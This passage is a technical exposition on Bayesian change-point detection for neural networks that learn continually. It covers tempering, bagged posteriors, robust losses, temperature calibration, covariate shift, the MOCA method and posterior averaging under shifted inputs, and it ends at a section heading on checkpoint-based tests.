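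The selected value looks too small. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, whereas the best methods' average error of 0.07 to 0.08 in probability implies an average error of at least 0.2 in log-odds. Uncertainty about the weights and real drift in the prices may each account for some of the difference. We cannot use the change probability to determine how much is due to drift, because underestimating the noise would also raise it.

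Overestimated noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the true noise variance is half the assumed variance throughout, and the parameters change by the usual amount relative to their actual uncertainty. With $\kappa_0 = 0.5$, the log-odds after the change average −0.049 per parameter, or −491 for 10,000 parameters, so the model would assign a probability of practically zero to the change.

### From linear models to networks

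The calculation carries over exactly to networks in which only a final linear layer keeps learning, if the noise is Gaussian and the model treats its variance as known. The robot controller of Yadav and colleagues has such a layer, and the outputs of its frozen network replace the predictors. In practice $\kappa$ varies across directions in parameter space, because the old data determine some combinations of weights better than others, but $\log B$ is still a sum with one term per direction.

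When training updates all the weights, the formula holds only approximately, and only if the fit stays close enough to the old weights that the outputs change almost linearly. In that case, $p$ is the number of directions in weight space that the batch provides information about. Directions that don't affect the outputs aren't counted, so a network with 100,000 weights may behave like a much smaller linear model. Multiplying 0.0134 by the number of weights therefore doesn't give a valid prediction.

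Gaussian approximations to a network's evidence are similarly local. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) acknowledges that this approximation may not always be sufficient. The lower bound in Li and colleagues' method introduces further errors, which the linear calculation does not include.

Image classifiers also have no separate noise variance, so the wrong-noise example is only an analogy for them. The closest counterpart is overconfidence about labels. If a classifier assigns probability 0.99 to its predicted labels for new images but is right only 90% of the time, its squared errors are about ten times what its probabilities imply. These errors could affect a change variable in the same way as underestimated noise. The effect would depend on whether changing the weights can reduce the errors, and nobody appears to have measured it.

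In the image experiments of Li and colleagues, another violation probably had the opposite effect. Their batches reuse the same photographs, so the old network has already fitted the labels in each new batch, and its errors are smaller than on new images. In the linear model with $\kappa_0 = 0.5$, a batch that exactly repeated the old data would contribute −0.112 nats per parameter, about ten times the correct average for no change. This reuse may be another reason greedy search missed most of the changes, although the rotations and other transformations make the repetition inexact.

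One common criticism of the evidence applies less to change variables than to other uses in deep learning. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) shows that a trained network architecture with higher evidence can perform worse on new data. The ordinary evidence measures how well a model predicts the data starting from its prior, and a network may predict badly at first but well after training. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes a conditional evidence, which scores only the later data, after the model has learned from the earlier data. The evidence for a change variable is already conditional, because it scores each new batch given all the previous ones. However, conditioning does not correct a wrong noise variance, because the linear calculation above also conditions on the old data.

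## Correcting the change probability: tempering, bagging and robust losses

Li and colleagues divided the evidence by 20,000. This is a strong form of tempering, which raises a likelihood to a power below 1 to reduce the influence of the data. Statisticians also correct overconfident posteriors by averaging them over resampled data (bagging) or by replacing the likelihood with a loss that limits the effect of outliers (a robust loss). Each correction assumes a different kind of model error, and none was designed for a change variable in a large network.

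### A tolerance for model error

Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive tempering by assuming that the observed data are a slightly distorted version of ideal data that follow the model exactly. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the model producing data within a distance $R$ of the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data as in an ordinary posterior. The distance $R$ has an exponential prior with mean $1/\alpha$.

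If relative entropy (another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the distance, a parameter setting at distance $D$ gets the weight $P(R > D) = e^{-\alpha D}$. For $n$ observations, $nD$ equals the negative log-likelihood plus a constant, so this weight amounts to raising the likelihood to the power $\alpha/n$. In smaller samples the ideal data also vary by chance, and allowing for this gives the power

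$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}.$$

The $n$ observations then count as $n\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ observations, which is always less than $\alpha$.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a fair coin whose recorded tosses come up heads 51% of the time because of errors. They allow for an error of about 0.02 in this share, which gives $\alpha = 1{,}250$. By their formulas, after 100,000 tosses with exactly 51% heads, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior probability is 0.96. If 56% of the tosses are heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to 0.004.

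Solving the formula for $\alpha$ gives $\alpha = n/(T-1)$, so a temperature equal to the batch size corresponds to $\alpha \approx 1$ and an average tolerance of 1 nat per observation. For $T = 20{,}000$, the tolerance is 1.2 nats per image on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on SVHN. The labels are practically certain given the image, so a network's relative entropy from the true labels is its loss. A network that is right two thirds of the time has a loss of about 1 nat. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of 2.3 nats, and an exponential prior with mean 1 gives a 10% probability to a tolerance larger than that.

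It is hard to think of a reason to choose such a large tolerance deliberately. In an earlier version of their paper, Miller and Dunson (2015) suggest $\alpha \approx 2\sigma^2/\delta^2$ for regression models whose predictions may be off by about $\delta$. An $\alpha$ of 1 allows errors of 1.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. In a simulation, Miller and Dunson allowed for errors of 0.2 standard deviations, which gives $\alpha = 50$. For a CIFAR-10 batch, this $\alpha$ would mean a temperature of about 330.

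In the same simulation, with 10,000 points from a slightly curved relation, the ordinary 95% intervals of a linear model missed three of the six coefficients by a wide margin. The coarsened intervals contained all six, but at least one was much wider than necessary. Tempering discards useful information when the model is more accurate than the tolerance allows for.

### Tempering the weights or only the change probability

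Miller and Dunson temper the likelihood before averaging over the parameters. Li and colleagues average over the weights first and then temper the result, so their temperature affects the change probability but not the fitted weights:

$$\underbrace{\int p(D_t \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w \mid s_t, D_{1:t-1})\,dw}_{\text{tempering the weights}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\left(\int p(D_t \mid w)\, p(w \mid s_t, D_{1:t-1})\,dw\right)^{1/T}}_{\text{tempering the change probability}}$$

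The table shows the difference in the one-mean model. It gives the log-odds of a change when the old estimate and the batch are each based on 10,000 points, with $\beta = 2/3$ and $\xi_0 = 0$. In the last column, the learner has tempered all its data from the start, so the old estimate and the batch each count as 100 points.

| Gap | No tempering | Change probability tempered, $T = 100$ | Weights tempered, $T = 100$ |
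|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | −0.001 | −0.11 |
| 0.05 | 1.14 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 19.9 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 499.9 | 5.00 | 4.89 |

Tempering the change probability shrinks the reward for a large gap and the penalty for broadening by the same factor, so the sign of their difference never changes. Tempering the weights shrinks only the reward, so a gap of 0.05 then counts as evidence against a change. This is reasonable if the model's own errors could produce a gap that small.

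This matters most when the log-odds have the wrong sign. In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters and a noise variance 1.5 times the assumed one throughout, the log-odds averaged +384 although nothing had changed. Dividing them by any temperature $T$ leaves them positive. Tempering the weights with $T = 1.5$ raises the assumed noise variance to the true one and restores the correct average of −116, but this requires knowing that the factor is 1.5.

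*On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* reports that even a vanishingly small probability of misspecification makes the best power strictly less than 1. That result concerns the posterior over parameters, so it supports tempering the weights, but it doesn't support a power of 1/20,000. If Li and colleagues had tempered the weights that strongly, a batch of 16,700 images would have counted as about one image, and the network would have learned almost nothing from it.

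Tempering the weights is also less convenient because a new temperature changes every fit, so the network must be retrained, whereas the temperature of a stored difference between bounds can be changed afterward. In a stream, it also matters whether the tolerance applies to each batch or to all the data. With the power $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ on each of 100 large batches, the stream counts as about $100\alpha$ observations, so an error that all the batches share can still lead to near-certainty.

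### Averaging over resampled data

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) instead averages the posterior probability over many resampled data sets. For a change variable, one would draw $M$ points with replacement from the batch, compute $m$, repeat about 100 times and take the mean of $m$.

Bagging works well when chance decides which of two wrong models gets the higher probability. With the two equally wrong models of a fair coin, a million tosses almost always gave one model a probability above 0.99. Huggins and Miller prove that the bagged probability in such cases is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if $M = n$, so only 2% of data sets would produce such certainty. If $M$ grows more slowly than $n$ but faster than $\sqrt{n}$, the bagged probability approaches one half. Bagging also helps when one model is better. In one of their examples, the ordinary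 posterior overwhelmingly favors the worse model in about 1 in 50 data sets, while the bagged posterior gives that model a probability above 0.9 in about 7 in 100,000.

For a network, each resample requires two new fits, so greedy search would need about 200 fits per batch instead of 2. Smaller resamples reduce the computation. Huggins and Miller recommend $M = n^{0.95}$ by default and $n^{0.75}$ when the model is badly wrong and data are plentiful. For a CIFAR-10 batch, these are about 10,250 and 1,470 images. By their formula, it takes about 145 of the smaller resamples to include every image with 95% probability. This is about 13 times the ordinary amount of training if the number of passes stays the same.

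A bigger obstacle than computation is that their theorem requires the best versions of the two models to predict differently, whereas "change" and "no change" share the same weights and hence the same best version. We can calculate what happens instead in the one-mean model. The average of a resampled batch scatters around the average of the real batch, which scatters around the true mean. If the old estimate and the batch have $n$ points each, resampling raises the variance of the gap between the old estimate and the batch average from $2\sigma^2/n$ to $3\sigma^2/n$. The hypothesis of a change implies a variance of only $2.5\sigma^2/n$.

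Resampling therefore produces stronger apparent evidence of a change than a real change of the assumed size does. For 10,000 independent parameters, it raises the average log-odds from −116 to +384 when nothing has changed, so bagging would put $m$ at practically 1 on every batch. Smaller resamples don't solve the problem. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the log-odds still average +15, when they should average −5.

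Resampling can still help diagnose a misspecified model. Huggins and Miller compare the ordinary posterior variance $v$ of a parameter with its bagged variance $v^*$, which should be twice as large if the model is correct and $M = n$. Their mismatch index, $1 - 2v/v^*$, is positive if the ordinary posterior is overconfident. If the true noise variance is 1.5 times the assumed one, the index is 0.2, below their default cutoff of 0.3 for serious mismatch. An error too small to trigger this check would be enough to reverse the change probability of a large model.

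### One outlier and a false change point

Tempering based on relative entropy is meant for slight errors in the shape of a distribution, and Miller and Dunson point out that other distances are better for outliers. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) uses total variation distance, which limits the share of the data that may be arbitrarily wrong. It shows that re-weighting the observations approximately maximizes the coarsened likelihood.

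Outliers are a particular problem for run-length methods because a fresh prior assigns much higher density to extreme values than an established run does. Suppose a run of 100 points has mean 0, the noise variance is 1, the fresh prior for the mean has variance 100, and the hazard is 1/100. A new point at distance $x$ from the run's mean then gives log-odds of about $0.49x^2 - 6.9$ in favor of a change. One point 3.8 standard deviations away makes a change more likely than not, and one 6 standard deviations away raises the change probability $m$ to 0.99998.

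Giving the noise heavier tails helps little. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2018) explains that a Student's t distribution for the noise makes an outlier more probable under both the old run and the fresh prior. The ratio of the two densities, on which $m$ depends, therefore hardly changes.

They instead replace the log density of a new observation with a score that has a lower limit. If $f$ is the predictive density and $b > 0$ is the parameter of the β-divergence, the score is

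$$\frac{f(x)^b}{b} - \frac{1}{1+b}\int f(z)^{1+b}\,dz.$$

As $f(x)$ approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, but this score levels off at a finite value. In the example above, setting $b = 0.15$ lowers $m$ from 0.99998 to 0.31 after the outlier at 6 standard deviations, and no single point, however distant, can raise it above 0.37. If the next point lands in the same place, $m$ rises to 0.99, so detection is delayed by one observation. For linear regression, Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, a single observation never makes a change more probable than not, as long as the predictive variance does not become too small.

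They tested this on well-drilling measurements that Adams and MacKay had also used, but left the outliers in. The standard method's most probable run length dropped to zero 145 times, and if each drop counts as a change, more than 90% of these alarms were false. Its most probable complete segmentation still labeled eight outliers as changes, giving a false discovery rate above 40%. The robust method labeled no outliers as changes, and its squared prediction error was 10% lower. On nitrogen oxide levels from 29 London stations, the robust method found a single change, when the congestion charge was introduced in 2003, whereas over 90% of the standard method's discoveries were false.

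The robust method needs an approximate fit for every run length at every step. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) also criticizes it as extremely sensitive to $b$. The paper's alternative fits the parameters by score matching, which compares the slope of the model's log density with that of the data, and gives less weight to regions where outliers fall. For many common distributions the update has a closed form, which made the method over ten times faster in the paper's experiments. On the day in April 2013 when a false Twitter message briefly sent the Dow Jones index down, the standard method reported three change points and the new method reported none.

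Neither method carries over directly to a network that classifies large batches. Score matching differentiates the density with respect to the data, which isn't possible for class labels. The β-divergence could treat all the labels in a batch as a single observation, but if the loss is 1 nat per image, their joint probability is about $e^{-16{,}700}$. With $b = 0.15$, the term $f^b$ is then zero to more than a thousand decimal places whether or not there was a change. Even for much smaller observations, Knoblauch and colleagues reduced their initial $b$ for the parameter posterior from 0.05 for one series to 0.005 for the 29 stations. Scoring the images one at a time would limit the effect of a mislabeled photograph, but thousands of slight errors could still add up.

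In *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, Duran-Martin (2025) gives suspected outliers less weight in the likelihood and tests the method on small networks that learn online. The method needs about as much computation as a standard filter. On a linear regression with heavy-tailed noise, combining it with run-length inference avoided the excess segments that the standard method produced.

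Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, show that tempering cannot replace a robust loss. Tempering with a single power changes the width of the limiting posterior but not its location, and an outlier has limited influence only if the slope of the loss is bounded. They also warn against losses that level off completely, because then even moving every data point arbitrarily far away cannot make the posterior arbitrarily bad. A change detector with such a loss could treat a real change as a long series of outliers.

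### Choosing a temperature from data

Li and colleagues set their temperature using the approximate number of observations. Syring and Martin (2018), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, instead choose a power $\omega$ for the likelihood so that 95% credible regions contain the true parameter in 95% of data sets. They resample the data many times, compute a credible region for each resample, and count how many regions contain the estimate from the original data. If too few do, they lower $\omega$ and try again.

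When the assumed noise variance is $\sigma^2$ and the true one is $\psi^2$, the correct power for a normal mean is $\omega = \sigma^2/\psi^2$. Its inverse is the temperature of 1.5 that corrected the change probability above. In another example, a simplified likelihood treats all pairs of correlated observations as independent, and the procedure returns $\omega = 0.015$, or a temperature of 67. The corrected posterior matches the exact one for the mean but is somewhat too wide for the variance, because a single power can change the posterior's overall spread but not its shape.

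*Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (Tamano and Tomo, 2025) corrects the posterior's shape. The method draws parameters from the posterior, then shifts and stretches the draws so that their covariance matches the estimated sampling covariance of the parameters. In large samples the result is the same for any power within a fixed range, so the temperature doesn't need tuning. But the theory assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, and the image network has more weights than a batch has images. The full covariance matrix of those weights would have up to ten billion entries.

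Both methods target parameter regions because a single data set shows roughly how much a parameter estimate would vary between samples. Syring and Martin measure this variation by resampling, and Tamano and Tomo estimate it with a large-sample formula. Neither approach works for the change variable $s_t$, because all the points in a batch come from the same side of the change. $s_t$ therefore never varies within a batch, which leaves no frequency to compare with $m$. Calibrating the weights can still improve $m$ indirectly, as in the noise example, if the learner tempers the old and new data alike. But Altamirano and colleagues consider coverage-based methods unsuitable for online use and set their own power another way.

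Calibrating $m$ directly requires batches with known $s_t$. One would record $L_1 - L_0$ for each batch and fit $T$ and $\xi_0$ by minimizing the log score, which amounts to logistic regression with slope $1/T$. If the difference between the bounds were unrelated to real changes, the fitted $T$ would be very large and the predicted probability would be the base rate. If the difference separated the changes perfectly, the fit would set $T$ to its minimum of 1, and a hundred batches would be too few to check whether the resulting certainty was justified. Greedy search would also need a new run for each $\xi_0$, because $\xi_0$ affects which weights the learner keeps.

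The known changes could come from simulation. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2024) widens approximate posteriors by extending simulation-based calibration, which checks a method on data simulated from the model. The equivalent here would be to draw weights from the old posterior, move some of them by the assumed amount, generate labels and compare $m$ with the known $s_t$. This could correct errors from the lower bound but not errors in the model, because the simulated data follow the model exactly. Transforming real images, as Li and colleagues did, also accounts for errors in the model, but a temperature fitted to rotations may be wrong for fog or a new camera.

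A correction fitted at one point in a stream may fail later in the same stream. In the example with underestimated noise, when the old data are worth one batch, the log-odds average +384 without a change and +759 with one, so subtracting 550 separates the two cases almost perfectly. When the old data are worth nine batches, the averages are +113 and +131. Subtracting 550 would then make the learner miss every change, and dividing by a constant $T$ would not help, because it doesn't change the sign of the log-odds.

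## Whether a change in the inputs alone can move the change probability

Fitting a temperature to known changes requires deciding what counts as a change. In their image experiments, Li and colleagues counted every new combination of rotation, scaling and translation, so the changes they recorded were changes in the inputs. But their networks model only the labels given the inputs, so new inputs can affect the change variable only through the labels that come with them.

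### An unlabeled batch carries no evidence

Suppose that a batch of inputs $X_t$ arrives before its labels. To compute the evidence at this stage, the learner has to add up the probabilities of every set of labels $Y$ that the batch could have:

$$\sum_{Y}\int p(Y\mid X_t,w)\;p(w\mid s_t,D_{1:t-1})\,dw=\int p(w\mid s_t,D_{1:t-1})\,dw=1.$$

Without labels, the evidence is 1 for both values of $s_t$, because the probabilities of all possible labels sum to 1 for any setting of the weights. The log-evidence difference is therefore zero, and $m$ stays at its prior value whether the inputs are familiar photographs, photographs from a new camera or pure static. The lower bounds give the same result, because the ELBO has no term for fit without labels and its maximum is 0 under both hypotheses.

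The same holds for the general framework of Duran-Martin and colleagues, who call the inputs "unmodelled". In its Bayesian form, new data affect the auxiliary variable only through the probability of the outputs given the inputs. Li and colleagues describe their method as suitable for covariate shift, which is right in the sense that it can adapt once labels arrive. Their unsupervised version models the data points themselves, so a change in the inputs would count as evidence of a change point.

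A conditional model could use unlabeled inputs if the prior log-odds depended on them. A separate detector would compare the new inputs with the old ones, and its output would replace the constant $\xi_0$. All the early evidence would then come from the detector, which would need its own calibration.

### The same unfamiliar input with different labels

The two-line regression shows what $m$ measures when the labels arrive. The model has seen 20 points from the line $y = 0.7x - 0.5$, with inputs between −1 and 1, and the next input is $x = 3$. The prior probability of a change is 0.35 and $\beta = 1/3.5$, as before.

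| What happens at $x = 3$ | Kind of shift | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| The label has not arrived | Unknown | 0.35 |
| The label is 1.6, on the old line | Covariate | 0.26 |
| The label is 0.2, because the true relation was always flat beyond $x = 1$ | Covariate | 0.78 |
| The label is 0.2, because the relation has just become flat beyond $x = 1$ | Covariate and concept | 0.78 |

In the second row, the inputs have moved far outside their old range and $m$ has fallen. The old data leave some uncertainty about the slope, which affects predictions more at $x = 3$ than near zero. At $x = 3$, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.49 under the old posterior and 0.76 under the broadened one, so a correct prediction is noticeable evidence against broadening. At $x = 0$, a correct prediction would have lowered $m$ only to 0.34.

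The third row is also a pure covariate shift, but the straight line was a good approximation only on the old inputs, so loosening the weights is sensible and $m$ rises. The fourth row adds a concept shift, but $m$ is the same as in the third row. No method could distinguish these two rows from the data alone, because none of the old points lies beyond $x = 1$.

If a classifier is already right on the new inputs, $m$ has a simple upper limit. The labels cannot have a probability above 1 under any hypothesis, so the log-odds of a change cannot exceed $\xi_0$ plus the old network's total loss on the batch, averaged over its weight posterior. For example, 100 images from a new camera with an average loss of 0.01 nats have a total loss of 1 nat. If the prior probability of change is 1/250, $m$ is at most 0.011, however different the images look. For 16,700 images with the same average loss, the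 upper limit on the log-odds is 167 nats above $\xi_0$. A high $m$ is then possible even though the network is nearly always right, because tiny improvements in predicting the labels of many images can add up.

When a network fails on the new inputs, $m$ can rise, but only if the broadened prior predicts the new labels better than the old posterior does. If fog hides the objects completely and every plausible setting of the weights gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, accuracy falls to chance. But the evidence is the same under both hypotheses, so $m$ doesn't change.

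### Which event the probability forecasts

To check whether $m$ is calibrated under a covariate shift, an experimenter has to choose which event to compare it with. In the model, $s_t = 1$ means that the weights behind the new batch came from the broadened prior. This event can't be observed in a real stream, so the experimenter has to substitute one that can. One option is a change in the input distribution. Another is that the weights fitted with the broadened prior predict held-out data from the same period better than the weights fitted without it, which the experimenter can measure by keeping both fits.

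A detector can score perfectly or badly depending on which event its change probability $m$ is taken to forecast. Suppose that 100 of 300 batches bring a new transformation of the images, but the network already handles the transformation in 60 of them. A detector sets $m$ to 1 on the 40 batches the network can't handle and to 0 on the rest. It perfectly forecasts whether the weights needed loosening. But if $m$ is scored as a forecast of whether the inputs changed, its Brier score is 0.20, hardly better than the 0.22 of a constant forecast of one third, and its log score is infinite because $m$ is 0 on 60 batches where the inputs did change.

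*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result on language tasks. Its system, FiUni, reuses or extends an existing subspace for related data and creates a new one for data that are distinct enough. The stream held up to 1,000 examples from each task in turn, with no marked boundaries. FiUni created a new subspace when the stream moved from CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another, to WiC, a test of word meanings. When the stream moved from MNLI to CB, which are similar tasks, FiUni only extended the old subspace. It also extended a subspace partway through a single task, SST-2, when the data became more varied. If the task boundaries count as the true change points, the extension between MNLI and CB is a miss and the one within SST-2 is arguably a false alarm, although both may have been good ways to allocate weights.

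### MOCA, a method that also models the inputs

To respond before the labels arrive, a method must assign a probability to the inputs. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (Harrison, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) presents such a method, MOCA (meta-learning via online changepoint analysis). Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. It usually requires someone to mark where each task begins and ends. Most Bayesian methods for continual learning also need these task labels, at least during training, according to the survey *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025). MOCA instead infers the boundaries by running the run-length method on top of the network.

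For every possible run length $r$, MOCA stores a probability $b_t(r)$ and a summary $\eta_{t-1}[r]$ of the data in that run. Each new example $(x_t, y_t)$ leads to two updates:

$$b_t(r\mid x_t)\propto p(x_t\mid \eta_{t-1}[r])\,b_t(r),\qquad b_t(r\mid x_t,y_t)\propto p(y_t\mid x_t,\eta_{t-1}[r])\,b_t(r\mid x_t).$$

Between the two updates, MOCA predicts the label by averaging the predictions of all run lengths, weighted by $b_t(r \mid x_t)$. After the second update, it advances the run lengths in the usual way, with a constant hazard $\lambda$. As in Fearnhead and Liu's version, $r = 0$ means the newest example itself belongs to a new task, so the probability of a change depends on that example.

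The training loss is the negative log probability of each label at the moment of prediction. Every operation in the recursion is differentiable, so the gradient of this loss passes back through the run-length probabilities into the network. Training therefore jointly shapes the network's features, its prior for a new task and its ability to recognize a change. Harrison and colleagues trained on stretches of 100 examples. Each stretch begins as if a new task had just started, which makes changes seem more frequent than they are. As a compromise, Harrison and colleagues suggest a length of about $1/\lambda$. After training, the network stays fixed and only the summaries change. A detected change resets them fully to the trained prior.

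MOCA's regression version performs Bayesian linear regression on features from the network. It does not model the inputs and assumes that they have the same distribution in every task, so the first update, which uses only the input, does not move the change probability. Harrison and colleagues note that this version cannot detect a change until it has made a bad prediction and incurred the loss, as the sum over labels above implies.

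The classification version works differently. The network maps each image to a vector $z$ of 64 numbers, and every class has a Gaussian distribution over these vectors with an unknown mean. Adding up over the classes gives a density for an image whose label is still unknown:

$$p(z\mid\eta)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid\eta)\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(z;\,\mu_y,\,\Lambda_y^{-1}+\Sigma_y\right).$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the current estimate of the class mean, $\Lambda_y$ is its precision, and $\Sigma_y$ is the spread of images within the class. Suppose the hazard is 0.01, the current run has contained only red digits, and a blue digit arrives whose density is 1,000 times higher under the fresh prior than under the current run. The probability of a change rises from 0.01 to 0.91 before the digit's label arrives.

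A NeurIPS reviewer of *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (2020) asks about the opposite case, in which the images stay the same and only the labeling rule changes. In the reviewer's example, a system sorts pictures of sailboats first by width and then by length. The first update would provide no evidence of this change, and would probably count slightly against it, because the current run predicts familiar images better than a fresh prior does. The second update could still detect the change after at least one surprising label.

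Modeling the inputs brings back the problem of overcounted evidence. Harrison and colleagues treat the 64 numbers as independent within each class to save memory and computation. If several of the numbers depend on the same feature of an image, such as its color, the density counts that feature several times. Training penalizes this only when it makes the label predictions worse, so MOCA can predict labels well even when its run-length probabilities are too extreme.

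### How much the inputs helped

Harrison and colleagues compared MOCA with sliding windows, which learn only from a fixed number of recent examples. In most experiments, they also compared it with an "oracle" that knows when every change occurs. They varied how often the task changed and gave MOCA the correct hazard.

| Experiment | What a change does | Outcome for MOCA |
|---|---|---|
| Sine curves | Draws a new phase (0 to π) and amplitude (0.1 to 5) | Close to the oracle; usually detects a change in one step |
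| Wheel bandit | Draws a new radius (0 to 1) that decides which actions pay | Some changes take several steps to detect |
| Basketball | A player begins a new movement | Better predictions than the baselines |
| Rainbow MNIST | Draws a new color, rotation and size for handwritten digits, from 56 combinations | Close to the oracle at most hazards |
| miniImageNet | Draws a new kind of image within each of five broad classes | Better than every sliding window, but well short of the oracle |

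The shifts in Rainbow MNIST are covariate shifts, because a digit keeps its label whatever its color. There are seven colors, so a change alters the color with probability 6/7, and the new color is then strong evidence of a change before MOCA makes its prediction. Giving the trained model the exact change times made almost no difference to its accuracy.

On miniImageNet, the same information produced a large improvement at every hazard. The inputs change there too. For example, one broad class consists mostly of dog breeds, and a change might replace one breed with another. But the density model has to distinguish the new breed from the old one using kinds of images absent from its training data, which is presumably much harder than detecting a new color. A probability model for the inputs therefore gives early warning only of changes that its features represent clearly.

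The wheel bandit shows how much the position of the inputs matters when only outcomes provide evidence of a change. Each input is a random point in a disk of radius 1, and a change moves the boundary at which certain actions stop earning rewards. If the boundary moves from 0.4 to 0.6, only points between the two radii can reveal the change, and these make up 20% of the disk. Even at those points, the learner must choose the one action whose reward has changed to detect it. As a result, the inferred run lengths were less certain than for sine curves, where nearly every point is informative.

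These results concern predictions. For the run-length probabilities, Harrison and colleagues show only example runs with the true changes marked, which is too little to establish calibration. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that MOCA was given the true hazard, which nobody would know in an application without marked tasks. In an experiment on sine curves with a hazard of 0.2, predictions improved steadily as more of the changes were marked at test time, but marking changes during training hardly helped. The inferred changes were therefore good enough for training, but relying on them at test time made the predictions less accurate than marked changes would have.

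The later robot controller of Yadav and colleagues resembles MOCA's regression version, but it does not train the network through the change recursion. Its change probability depends only on how well the controller predicts the robot's motion, so a gust of wind can move that probability only after it pushes the robot off its predicted path. Yadav and colleagues prove that the controller's extra loss, compared with a learner that knows when every shift occurs, grows linearly with the number of shifts but only logarithmically with time.

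### Weights that the old inputs never tested

In the cases so far, the old posterior has been a reasonably good guide to the new inputs, or has at least been uncertain about them. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that a nearly exact posterior can make a network much worse on shifted inputs. The study used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a compute-intensive method that samples weights from a close approximation to the true posterior. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, averaging over these samples beat a conventionally trained network by 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions that people can still recognize, averaging reached 44% accuracy, while the conventional network reached 69%.

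The explanation involves pixels that never vary in the training data, such as the corner pixels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which are always black and have the value zero. Because these pixels are zero, the first-layer weights that multiply them do not affect any prediction on the training data. The likelihood therefore does not depend on these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise later brightens the corners, the network multiplies the noise by weights drawn at random from the prior. Conventional training looks for the most probable weights, which for these pixels are zero under the usual prior, so the trained network ignores the corners.

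Izmailov and colleagues prove the same for any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. For instance, if two neighboring pixels are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. The random contributions pass through nonlinear units, so they do not cancel when the network averages over many draws. They would cancel from a linear model's average prediction, but would still widen its uncertainty.

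The networks of Li and colleagues have an independent Gaussian for every weight, which offers some protection. Fixing the sum of two weights requires narrowing both Gaussians, which also narrows the distribution of their difference. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a fully connected network trained on MNIST by each method.

| Test images | Conventional training | Independent Gaussians | Near-exact posterior |
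|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

The approximation that can bias the change probability thus makes the predictions more robust. It doesn't help with an input that is always zero, because an independent Gaussian can exactly match the prior of a single unused weight.

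Broadening makes the problem of such unused weights worse, because every accepted change increases the variance of all weights, and no data reduce it again for the unused ones. With $\beta = 2/3$, ten accepted changes make an unused weight's variance 58 times that of the original prior. A partial return to the original prior, which Li and colleagues used for the gas sensors, would avoid this growth. Yadav and colleagues prove that their controller's predictive variance stays bounded after repeated changes, but their proof assumes that the data in every stable stretch are informative about every direction of the features.

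Unused weights can also lower $m$ when the predictions get worse. Consider a linear regression with a noise variance of 0.1, in which one feature was always zero, so its weight still has a standard Gaussian prior. The other weights are known exactly. A fault now sets the feature to 1 without affecting the labels. The variance of the predictions rises from 0.1 to 1.1, which increases the average log loss by 0.74 nats per point. With $\beta = 2/3$, broadening the prior would raise the variance to 1.6 and make the predictions even worse, so the first label favors "no change" by 0.17 nats on average, and $m$ correctly falls.

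The image experiments of Li and colleagues were a weak test of this kind of failure. On MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks coped best with rotation, scaling, translation and shear. A translated image, for example, consists of nearly the same small patches as the original, so the patterns a convolutional layer relies on stay intact, whereas noise breaks them. A stream that alternated between clean and noisy images would show whether the change variable still works when the old posterior is a poor guide.

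As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer with covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. This prior favors weights close to zero in directions in which the training inputs never vary. It made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles of conventionally trained networks on many corruptions, though not on images with altered contrast. The prior did not help when a misleading feature varied strongly in training and then disappeared.

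*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead lets the prior over the weights depend on the input that the network is about to classify. Predictions become less certain for inputs far from the training data, and the paper reports better accuracy and calibration under covariate shift than existing methods. An unlabeled input then affects the weights, but it still could not move $m$, because the probabilities of the possible labels sum to 1 under any prior over the weights.

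## Testing a network's losses against a saved copy of itself

Variational beam search computes its change probability by averaging over a network's weights, and small errors per weight can add up to thousands of nats. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) avoids this average. It trains the network normally, reduces each batch to one number, and applies a classical statistical test to those numbers. The test gives a yes-or-no decision with a bound on false detections, instead of a change probability.

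### Why the copy has to stay fixed

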